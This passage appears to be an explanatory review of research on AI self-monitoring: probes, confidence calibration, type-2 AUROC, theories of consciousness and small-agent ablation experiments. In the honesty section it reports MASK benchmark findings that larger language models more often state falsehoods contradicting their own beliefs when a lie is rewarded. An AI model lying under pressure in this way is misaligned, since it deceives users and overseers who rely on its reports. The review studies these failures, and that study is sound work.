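# Does a self-monitoring architecture help AI systems correct errors and report on themselves honestly?

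## What self-monitoring means and how it is measured

A self-monitoring architecture is one in which part of a system reads the system's internal states and estimates whether its processing is reliable. Psychologists call the human version metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Such monitoring also has a role in several theories of consciousness, including global workspace and higher-order theories. AI researchers' interest in it is mostly practical. Some expect that AI systems built or trained to monitor themselves would leave fewer mistakes uncorrected and be easier for people to oversee.

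A language model can contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones and still answer wrongly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 sampled attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". When the researchers had it check candidate answers one at a time, it rated "BMW" 0.941 likely to be true. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier they had fitted to the numbers the model computes while producing an output. The probe gave "BMW" 0.024 and ranked both correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones. This example is hand-picked, but the pattern held over about 1,700 questions and three models,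 where scores from the models' internal computations beat the best scores based on their outputs by 40 percent on average.

People hope for three things from self-monitoring. The first is that a system that monitors itself will leave fewer mistakes uncorrected. The second is that monitoring will let the system put its internal states, such as its confidence or its reasons, into words. The third and most ambitious is that these reports will be honest enough for a person to use them to supervise the system. Gemma's internal information did not produce any of these benefits. The answer stayed wrong, the self-check endorsed it, and an overseer who trusted the self-check would also have been wrong.

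Better error detection does not necessarily lead to better correction. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to language models working through mathematics problems. On one small model, the probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly, while the model stated an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5 in its incorrect solutions and 4.87 in its correct ones. Steering the model away from the "error" pattern raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and asking it to try again lowered accuracy by three. The researchers did not train the models to act on the signal, so the study leaves open whether training would have closed the gap between detection and correction.

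### Hidden states, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes these lists as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token from those scores. Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer relative of the model in the Volvo case, has 62 layers and keeps 5,376 numbers for each token.

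The part that performs the final conversion is called an output head, and a network can have more than one. Engineers can add a second head, called a verifier head, that reads the same 5,376 numbers and outputs a single number, the estimated chance that the model's answer is correct. A probe can have exactly the same form. The one that Yuan and colleagues fitted multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A verifier head is part of the system and its output can affect what happens next, whereas a probe is a research tool that doesn't change how the model runs. A successful probe therefore shows that some information is present, but not whether the model uses it, which is harder to establish.

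### Four things that go by the same name

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, complain that AI researchers now apply the word "metacognitive" to prompting tricks, confidence scores, tool use and memory. "Self-monitoring" is used just as loosely, for at least four different arrangements.

The simplest form of self-monitoring is a dedicated module. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents in a grid world and gave some of them a "Self-Model" that receives no direct input from the world. It reads 89 numbers from elsewhere in the agent: its memory, the contents of a shared workspace, the scores of the actions the agent is considering, and two measures of uncertainty. The module's output goes to the part of the agent that bets on whether the choice was right. Because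 the module is separate, Phua could remove it and see what stopped working.

A monitoring signal can also arise in training without anyone designing it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, located one in Gemma 3 27B at the line break immediately after the model's answer. The hidden state there already encodes an assessment of whether the answer fits the question, before the model is instructed to check it. When the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored the original hidden state at that one position, the model recovered about 74 percent of its ability to detect its errors, so the signal does influence behavior. *Verbalizable Representations* reports a similar but stranger trace. After training, an internal representation of the word "damn" appears when a model fails to suppress a thought it was instructed not to have.

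Kumaran and colleagues also tested a second pass, in which the same model reviews its own finished answer. When Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to trivia questions, it approved 98 percent of the correct ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent when it attempted each question again. Because a second pass works at least partly from the written answer, which any other reader could also inspect, an improvement does not by itself show that the model used information that only it could access.

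The last kind is the outside monitor, a separate system that reads the model's hidden states and reports to someone else, like the probe in the Volvo case. Strictly speaking, this is not self-monitoring. It matters as both a rival explanation and a rival product, since a probe that needs few resources and catches errors as well as a built-in monitor would leave little reason to build the monitor. Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available to later evaluation or control, wherever in the larger system that happens. A probe would therefore qualify if its reading triggers a second attempt, but not if the reading only ends up in a table of results.

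"Self-monitoring" covers three things that vary independently: a dedicated monitoring part, the information that part can read, and the training that makes the system act on the information or report it. Phua's agent has all three. Gemma 3 27B has no dedicated part, but it has the information and makes some use of it. The models that Yuan and colleagues studied had the information but did not use it.

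### Accuracy, calibration and type-2 AUROC

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, measures first-order processing, the work on the task itself. Measuring second-order processing, which deals with that work, requires a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. The confidence score may come from the model's word probabilities, from a number it states when asked, or from a head or probe. These scores need not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

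Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system gets 80 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 right. To compute the usual summary, expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

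Type-2 AUROC measures how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. "Type 2" is the psychologists' term for judgments about one's own answers, and AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the figure as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the calculation as the number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, divided by the total number of correct–incorrect pairs.

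Suppose a model answers six questions:

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Confidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | yes | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| D | yes | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| E | no | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| F | no | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is four in six, or 67 percent. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in seven of them, and the exception is D, which is correct but ranks below the wrong answer E. AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Average confidence is 0.62, fairly close to the 0.67 expected of a calibrated model, though six answers are far too few to measure calibration properly. If every confidence were halved, the order would be the same, so AUROC would still be 0.875. But average confidence would drop to 0.31 while accuracy stayed the same, and a user who discards every answer below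 0.5 would discard all six.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated while its confidence is useless for picking out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Real systems can show a milder tradeoff between calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence on trivia was better calibrated than its word probabilities (calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20) but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76).

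A model with an AUROC in that range can avoid most errors only by withholding many correct answers too. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs a quarter of the time. To cut errors to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

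Some papers use "calibration" to mean AUROC, which measures ranking. Phua labels type-2 AUROC "Metacognitive Calibration", so the finding that removing the Self-Model abolishes metacognitive calibration is about ranking, and the halved column above would score just as well on that test. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem "calibration blindness". If two systems are both right 65 percent of the time, but one always claims 65 percent confidence and the other always claims 99, no measure based on order will distinguish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

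AUROC is a better guide to self-monitoring than a plain correlation between confidence and correctness, which is affected by a person's general habit of rating high or low (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*). But AUROC also rises when the task gives clearer evidence, even if the monitoring hasn't improved. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction from psychology called meta-d′. This estimates how well an ideal observer would have to perform the task to produce the observed confidence ratings, then divides the result by how well the system performed. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the available information. GPT-5 and two other models fell short of 1 on all three tasks tested. Psychologists developed the method for questions with two possible answers, however, so it can't be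 applied to much of what people ask language models to do.

AUROC also cannot be calculated when a model makes no errors, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. This happened in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), where GPT-5.5 answered all 108 scored trials correctly. An overall AUROC can also hide large differences between subjects. For one of the 33 models in the dataset *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), the overall AUROC is 0.712, but its AUROC is 0.889 on applied subjects and at chance level on natural science.

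Question difficulty is the most troublesome confound for claims about self-monitoring. A signal that only tracks difficulty will score well when researchers pool many questions, even if it contains no information about the particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions after controlling for difficulty, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The Volvo case avoids this problem because all six candidates answered one question. It also shows again how much ranking and calibration can differ, since the probe ranked every candidate correctly but gave the correct answer, "Volvo", a score of only 0.080.

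### Honest reports and accurate ones

A report is honest if it matches what the system represents, and accurate if it matches the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) made this distinction early and noted that a system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, but may still be able to be completely honest.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They first raised a factual matter with a model in a setting that rewarded a falsehood. Then they asked about the same matter several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, whether or not the statement was true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early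 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but a developer cannot infer honesty from a score for factual knowledge.

A system's reports about itself are harder to grade because researchers have no reference to check them against. Gemma was dishonest when it rated "BMW" 0.941 only if the probe's 0.024 captures what the model represents about that answer. If the model makes no use of the information that the probe extracted, its self-check was honest but mistaken. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Yona and colleagues avoid this problem for expressions of doubt by asking that they match the model's tendency to give conflicting answers, which anyone can check by repeating the question. Under this standard, a model that is consistently sure and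 wrong makes what they call an "honest mistake". The standard would therefore help an overseer see where a model gives inconsistent answers, but it would not help with errors that the model makes consistently.

No single kind of experiment can test all three claims, so each kind of evidence should be weighed against the claim it addresses. Removing a module from a small agent can show that the agent's confidence depends on the module, but such an agent cannot describe its states in words. Probes can find information in a model but do not show that the model uses it. Self-correction trials do measure use, but a gain may come only from reconsidering the question. A model's description of its own states may be a plausible guess based on its training text, unless the experimenter has changed a state and seen the description change with it.

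## What theories of consciousness predict about error detection

Many theories of consciousness include self-monitoring, but they differ over what the mind monitors. In some, it judges how reliable a perception or decision is, while in others it only represents having a certain thought or tracks where its attention is going. The differences matter for AI because a system that tracks its own attention may not notice that it has added two numbers wrongly.

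### Five accounts of monitoring

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialized processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, that work fast and largely independently (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). Information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace distributes information but does not check it. If one processor detects a mistake, the workspace can pass the finding on to planning, memory and speech, but it can broadcast a false belief just as widely.

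*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) separates two abilities that people usually lump together as "consciousness". The first is global availability, or C1. The second is self-monitoring, or C2, which covers confidence, detecting one's own errors, and knowing what one does and doesn't know. The paper's example is the low-fuel light in a car. In an ordinary car, the light comes on but no other system responds, so the car drives past gas stations even if its GPS map shows them. With C1, the car's other systems would get the information and could respond to it. With C2, the car would also keep a list of its own subprograms, estimate how likely each one was to succeed, and revise the estimates when a part failed.

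Dehaene and colleagues describe C1 and C2 as largely independent in humans. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they haven't consciously noticed it, which is C2 without C1. Conversely, a false memory can come to mind without any accurate sense of how unreliable it is. A workspace might even make confidence less accurate, because unconscious perception weighs many interpretations by their probability, but only one enters the workspace at a time. Information about uncertainty is lost, and people feel surer than they should. A designer who gives a machine a workspace therefore has no reason to expect error detection to come with it. In their 2026 commentary on signs of a workspace inside a language model, Dehaene and Naccache link C1 and C2 more closely, writing that a system needs a model of its own capacities to route information flexibly.

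In *Consciousness and its function* (2008), the philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when the person also has a thought about being in that state. For example, a person's belief that it is raining is conscious if they also have the thought that they believe it is raining. This "higher-order thought" is usually unconscious itself. It identifies the belief but need not include any view on whether the belief is true. The theory therefore predicts that people can report their conscious thoughts, but not that they will notice when those thoughts are false.

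Reliability does matter in perceptual reality monitoring, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's version of higher-order theory. As *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) summarizes it, a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex classifies activity in the sensory areas as either noise or the effect of a real stimulus, and only activity classified as the effect of a real stimulus becomes a conscious perception. Dehaene and colleagues, including Lau, explain that a brain needs such a mechanism to tell imagination from perception, since both use the same sensory areas, and that hallucinations may occur when it fails. The theory covers one important kind of error, mistaking something self-generated for something perceived, but it gives no reason to expect the mechanism to improve arithmetic.

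Attention schema theory, from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, holds that the brain uses a simplified picture of its own attention to predict and control that attention. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) compares this schema to the brain's model of its own body. A schema could help a system notice that its attention had drifted, and so indirectly prevent some mistakes. The paper also cites experiments in which artificial agents with an attention schema cooperated better, which is a different benefit from catching errors.

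In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived indicators from several of these theories. Indicators are properties that make an AI system more likely to be conscious. The workspace indicators include specialized subsystems and a limited-capacity workspace. The indicator from perceptual reality monitoring is close to C2 and requires monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. The indicator from attention schema theory is a predictive model of the system's own attention that gives the system some control over it. The group's later article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses the same method. A system that met all of these indicators would be a stronger candidate for consciousness, but the method was not designed to predict how many mistakes the system would make.

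### Why detecting an error takes more than one signal

The clearest predictions about error detection come from a mathematical model of confidence in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017). The model describes a choice between two options, such as whether something on a screen is moving left (−1) or right (+1). The system receives a choice signal, the truth plus random noise, and answers +1 if the signal is above zero and −1 if it is below. Its confidence is the probability that this answer was correct, given the information the monitoring process has. If the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the answer is correct 84 percent of the time.

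Suppose confidence depends only on the choice signal. If both directions were equally likely to begin with, a signal of *x* makes the odds in favor of +1 equal to e^(2*x*). The system answers +1 only when *x* is above zero, so those odds are always better than even, and the same holds in reverse for −1. Confidence in the answer therefore falls toward 0.5 as the signal weakens but always stays above it, because the system would have given the other answer if the evidence had favored it.

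Such a system can still be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Weak signals lead to more mistakes than strong ones, so its type-2 AUROC will be above 0.5. But it can't judge that it has probably made a mistake.

Now suppose the system also has a monitoring signal which, like the choice signal, is the truth plus noise with a variance of 1. The noise in the two signals is independent. The monitoring process has only its own signal, the answer the system gave, and the fact that such answers are right 84 percent of the time. If the system answered +1, the odds that +1 is correct are 0.841 to 0.159, or 5.30, before the monitoring signal arrives. A monitoring signal of −1.5 multiplies these odds by e^(−3), or about 0.050, lowering them to 0.264. Confidence in the answer is then 0.264 divided by 1.264, or 0.21, so the system rates its own answer as probably wrong.

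| Monitoring signal | Multiplies the odds by | Odds that +1 is correct | Confidence in +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 7.39 | 39.2 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.30 | 0.84 |
| −0.83 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.050 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With these noise levels, the equations imply that confidence will fall below 0.5 for about 57 percent of wrong answers and 3 percent of right ones. A system that switched its answer every time this happened would raise its accuracy from 84 to 90 percent, but one that added the two signals before choosing would reach 92 percent. The improvement comes from the extra information, so a separate monitor is useful mainly when that information arrives after the choice or when the part that chooses can't access it.

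The benefit also shrinks as the two signals become more alike. The share of errors detected falls from 57 to about 30 percent if their noise has a correlation of 0.6, and to zero if the signals are identical. Fleming and Daw conclude that tighter coupling between deciding and monitoring can reduce insight even when the monitoring signal is as precise as before. An older model of confidence in memory implies instead that tighter coupling improves insight, because confidence then reflects the same evidence as the answer. Fleming and Daw left it to later experiments to decide between the two models.

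The circuit that makes a choice could also detect its own error if evidence keeps arriving afterwards. For example, a system that answered +1 on a signal of +0.5 and then received −1.5 would have a total of −1 and a confidence of 0.12 in its answer. Dehaene and colleagues consider this possible in people, but think parallel circuits better explain the speed of human error detection. In their account, one circuit produces the response while another works out the intended response from the same sensory data, and a mismatch between the two signals an error.

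Language models depart from the model's assumptions in ways that make errors easier to detect. When there are many possible answers, the best one may have a confidence of only 0.3, so low confidence alone does not show that another answer would be better. A language model also usually draws its words at random from its probabilities, so it can produce an answer that its own scores rank low, and those scores are then enough to detect the error. A verifier head that reads the same hidden state as the output head is not limited to the signal that determines the answer, because parts of that state may bear on correctness but have little effect on the answer. The probe in the Volvo case found this kind of information.

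Fleming and Daw also predict that people judge their choices better after making them than before, because the choice itself is evidence about the signal behind it. In an anagram experiment they reanalyzed, confidence separated right from wrong judgments better when people gave it after deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports a similar improvement in two further experiments. The model also predicts that overall confidence drops after a choice, but this happened in only one of the two. People do seem to judge their performance partly from their own behavior.

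### Human errors with and without awareness

Studies of humans and monkeys show that performance and monitoring can vary separately. Damage to the primary visual cortex can cause blindsight, in which patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still locate objects there. They believe they are guessing and can't tell which of their answers are likely to be right. Fleming and Daw cite patients with injuries at the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed a visual task with normal accuracy but whose confidence tracked their accuracy less well. They also cite an experiment in which researchers silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the direction of motion. The monkeys chose correctly as often as before but opted out of more trials, as if they had lost confidence.

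Interfering with monitoring left accuracy unchanged in these simple tasks, which is some evidence against the idea that a monitor improves the processing it monitors. The interference did change how the monkeys acted on their uncertainty. An AI system might likewise gain nothing from a monitor until it can act on the monitor's output, for example by declining to answer or trying again.

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, tested whether people can detect errors about something they haven't consciously seen. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and, 16 to 100 milliseconds after it appeared, surrounded its location with letters that could make it invisible. Participants pressed a key to indicate whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5, then reported whether they had seen it and whether they thought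 their answer was wrong, guessing about the answer if they had seen nothing. Because the same delay sometimes left the digit visible and sometimes didn't, the researchers could compare seen and unseen digits without changing the display.

When participants saw the digit, a wrong answer produced the error-related negativity, an electrical signal that peaks within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. When they did not see it, the signal was absent, however long the delay. Participants still identified their errors on unseen digits better than chance. Charles and colleagues propose two mechanisms: an all-or-none check on each answer, which requires awareness, and a cruder statistical estimate of confidence, which doesn't. Each experiment had usable data from only 13 people, but the second, which had less time pressure, reproduced the main results.

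In a follow-up, Charles and co-workers (2014) could tell from brain activity which hand a participant had used, whether or not the participant had seen the digit. They could tell which response was required, and whether the actual response was wrong, only when the participant had seen the digit. This suggests that awareness contributed a representation of the right response, separate from the response under way. The result fits the Fleming–Daw model well, because the brain needs such a representation to detect a mistake.

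But people don't always need to be aware of an error to respond to it. People told to look away from a target sometimes glance at it without noticing, and several studies have recorded the error-related negativity after these glances. These people know the instruction but don't realize they failed to follow it. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) questions whether such findings show unconscious error detection. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) cites studies in which people corrected their eye movements but had no memory of having made an error. According to *Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018), people with schizophrenia have impaired conscious error monitoring but intact unconscious monitoring. If people can detect and correct some mistakes unconsciously, engineers don't need to reproduce the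 conditions for consciousness to build a machine that does the same.

### Does awareness of a thought help to correct it?

Rosenthal argues that being aware of one's own thoughts adds little to reasoning, even though this awareness is the essence of consciousness in his theory. Thoughts lead to other thoughts and to actions because of what they are about. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will look for an umbrella whether or not they are aware of the belief or the desire. Rosenthal suspects that the awareness is a by-product of other useful abilities, particularly language.

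The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls had proposed an exception for long chains of reasoning, arguing that a person can find the faulty step only by having thoughts about each step. Rosenthal replies that a faulty step will probably conflict with something else the person believes, and that the conflict is enough to locate the error. The reply is convincing only when a conflicting belief exists. A mistake that fits everything else a system represents will cause no conflict, and such mistakes are the ones that most need an independent check.

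Rosenthal grants that some process may detect a conflict between two beliefs and suggest a change. That process would not make the beliefs conscious, because it would not represent the person as having them. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that consciousness brings benefits, but not a reason to doubt that an error monitor would. He also accepts that people do sums more efficiently when they work through them consciously, but he attributes this to expressing the steps in words. Other higher-order theorists think awareness is more useful. *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) defends the view that representing one's own thoughts has a significant function in conscious thinking, as distinct from perceiving or feeling.

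Even a useful monitor can be wrong about what it monitors. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (2022) uses the term "mild misrepresentation" for a higher-order state that describes a real mental state inaccurately. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, discusses the "radical" kind, in which the represented mental state does not exist. Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order theories can make sense of the radical kind. An AI system could honestly report exactly what its monitor represents while the monitor misdescribed the underlying processing, so developers would have to test the monitor against that processing.

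The philosopher Peter Carruthers raised a broader doubt in 2009, arguing that people know their own thoughts largely by interpretation, with the same ability they use to read other people's minds. They draw on their own behavior and circumstances, as well as their inner speech and mental images. If he is right, a person's sincere explanation of why they did something could be a plausible theory about themselves, with no direct connection to the actual cause.

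Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments on choice blindness as evidence that people can invent accounts of their own thinking. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons without access to the real ones, but not that they never have such access.

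Fleming and Daw's model partly supports Carruthers's view, since a system judges its own answer with the same calculation it would use to judge someone else's. But a person's monitoring process may also have an internal signal that an onlooker lacks, which can make self-interpretation more accurate than anyone else's interpretation. That advantage is less secure for AI, because researchers can record every hidden state of a model they have access to, so a well-made outside monitor could have as much information as the system's own.

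### The argument for metacognition in AI

People who want AI systems to have metacognition don't usually appeal to consciousness to justify it. Samuel Johnson and colleagues argue that AI handles unfamiliar and ambiguous problems badly because it lacks the strategies people use to manage their own thinking, such as recognizing the limits of what they know. They expect better metacognition to make AI more robust, easier to understand and safer. Ji and colleagues build on this work and object to "capability-first" development, which concentrates on task performance and adds monitoring afterward. Their definition of metacognition explicitly excludes conscious introspection.

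Ji and colleagues describe several steps by which monitoring can improve a result. First, something the model produces as it works, such as a chain of reasoning or a set of alternative answers, must yield a valid signal about how the work is going. A control policy must then turn that signal into a suitable action, such as looking for evidence, revising the answer or declining to give one. In more ambitious designs, the outcome also changes how the system behaves later. Failure at any of these steps can cancel the benefit. Their paper is a position paper rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that self-correction in current models is fragile and often depends on prompts, verifiers or other outside support.

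Some human evidence supports this argument, mostly from cases where people act on their confidence or share it. Dehaene and colleagues describe infants who could either point to the box that held a hidden toy or ask a parent for help. The infants asked for help specifically when they were likely to be wrong. In another experiment, pairs of adults who told each other how confident they were made better joint decisions than either member did alone. Neither result requires the monitor to improve the original judgment. Both groups did better because they had someone to turn to and a signal they could use to decide when to do so.

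Dehaene and colleagues also describe a simple way to build such a signal into a machine, by training a second network to predict how well the first will perform. The second network may have no information that the first lacked, except that it is trained on a record of which answers were wrong. It can therefore learn to detect mistakes that the first network still makes, so training can provide some of the independence that Fleming and Daw's model requires.

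## Small agents built with and without a self-monitor

Researchers can remove the monitoring part of a small neural network and leave everything else intact, which nobody can do cleanly in a brain. This shows whether the trained network depends on the monitor. Researchers can also train a second network without a monitor to see whether having one was an advantage, since the second network may learn to manage in some other way. Even then, a monitor usually adds parameters and training, and either could explain an improvement.

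### Betting on one's own answers

Phua's agents move around a small grid and see a seven-by-seven patch at a time. The simplest react only to what is in view, and others have an ordinary memory. The workspace agents also have four slots, each holding 16 numbers, whose contents go to the part of the agent that chooses actions. The Self-Model agents have this workspace plus the module that reads the agent's internal states. Phua trained all the agents to copy a hand-written program that always made the right move.

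In the first experiment, an agent glimpses one of two cues through visual noise and walks to one of two zones to show which it saw. On half the trials, it also states a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong. A confidence of 0.5 or lower counts as opting out and scores nothing. Phua trained 20 Self-Model agents from different random starting points and tested each one both intact and with the Self-Model's output replaced by zeros.

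Accuracy was 88.5 percent with the Self-Model and 88.2 percent without it. Without the Self-Model, type-2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.50 (chance), and the agents stated a confidence of about 0.54 on every trial. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories.

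The wiring guaranteed this result. The part of the agent that outputs confidence reads only the Self-Model, so when the Self-Model's output is always zero, the confidence cannot vary with the quality of the answer. The wiring also protected accuracy, because in this experiment the part that chooses actions reads the workspace and bypasses the Self-Model. Phua chose this wiring to get a clean separation, and the experiment shows that an agent can act competently with no usable confidence signal. But silencing any module that was the only input to the confidence output would have caused the same collapse, whether or not that module modeled the agent.

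The Self-Model agents also received training that the others didn't. Phua trained their confidence output to predict whether the agent's intended answer was right, using the correct answers for supervision. Agents without a Self-Model had an AUROC of about 0.50, but they hadn't been trained to make this prediction. The controls don't include a workspace-only agent with a confidence output trained the same way, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the module from the effect of the training.

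As a control, Phua compared the Self-Model, which compresses its 89 inputs into roughly two independent dimensions, with a standard statistical compression of about the same size. The Self-Model predicted correctness better, by 5.1 percent in AUROC. This shows that a compression trained to predict correctness beats one that isn't, but not that compression is necessary, since a confidence output might work by reading the whole workspace directly. In one agent whose Self-Model had failed to learn, a linear probe on the workspace did better than the Self-Model.

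Emptying the workspace while leaving the Self-Model switched on also destroyed the confidence information, and AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49, with both figures averaged the same way. Phua concludes that the workspace no longer held anything for the Self-Model to monitor. That is probably right, but the part that chooses actions also reads the workspace, so the agents had presumably lost their evidence about the cue and were guessing. They opted out on 13.6 percent of trials, up from 4.4 percent, but still bet on the other 86 percent. They would have opted out far more often if the monitor had detected the loss, but Phua had trained it only on agents with a working workspace, so its training included no failures of this kind.

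Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, avoided the wiring problem 15 years earlier. They built two-part networks. In their simulation of blindsight, one part learned to reproduce a pattern showing where a stimulus was. The other received the difference between each input and the first part's output for it, and learned to bet high when the first part was right and low when it was wrong. To imitate blindsight, they added noise to the input and left the link between the parts in place. Cutting the link would also have imitated blindsight, but they rejected this because it "would obviously result in a dissociation".

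Across 15 networks, accuracy hardly changed, at 80.0 percent with a clear input and 78.5 percent with a noisy one. The share of advantageous bets, meaning high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones, fell from 66 to 48.5 percent, which Pasquali and colleagues describe as chance level. Their own figures suggest something milder:

| Input | High bets on right answers | High bets on wrong answers | AUROC of the bets |
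|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 63% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Noisy | 37% | 9% | 0.64 |

With a noisy input, the networks were still four times as likely to bet high on a right answer as on a wrong one. The noise mostly made them bet high less often. A network that bet high every time would have made advantageous bets on about 80 percent of trials without monitoring anything, so the share of advantageous bets is a poor measure of self-knowledge. The noise weakened the monitoring, but much less than the drop in advantageous bets to 48.5 percent suggests.

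Their second simulation is better evidence that a monitor can learn something general. The networks had to recognize strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the betting part on random patterns, then reset the other part and trained it on the grammar without changing the betting part. The betting part had no training on grammatical strings, so it couldn't have memorized which ones to bet high on. After brief grammar training, the networks were right 71.8 percent of the time but bet advantageously on only 56 percent of trials.

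Longer training raised accuracy to 98 percent, and Pasquali and colleagues used it to represent the condition in which people know the rules and bet well. Longer training can't isolate the effect of better monitoring, because performance on the monitored task improved too. A newer version of the experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also varies training length, with 3 passes through the data for the condition without awareness and 12 for the condition with it.

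In all of these experiments, the bet comes after the answer and can't change it. So the experiments can show that a small network can learn when it is likely to be right, but not that it makes fewer mistakes as a result.

### Broadcasting and noise

Phua's other two experiments concern mistakes more directly. In one, a workspace agent sees two cues, walks around for a while, and then reports each cue when it receives a signal. With all four workspace slots working, agents got both reports right in 99.5 percent of episodes. With two slots they did so in 28.1 percent, and with none they never succeeded. Agents without a workspace did about as well as guessing, but Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace, so those agents never received them. The result shows that this task needs several slots when the cues can only reach the agent through them, but not that a workspace is better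 than ordinary memory.

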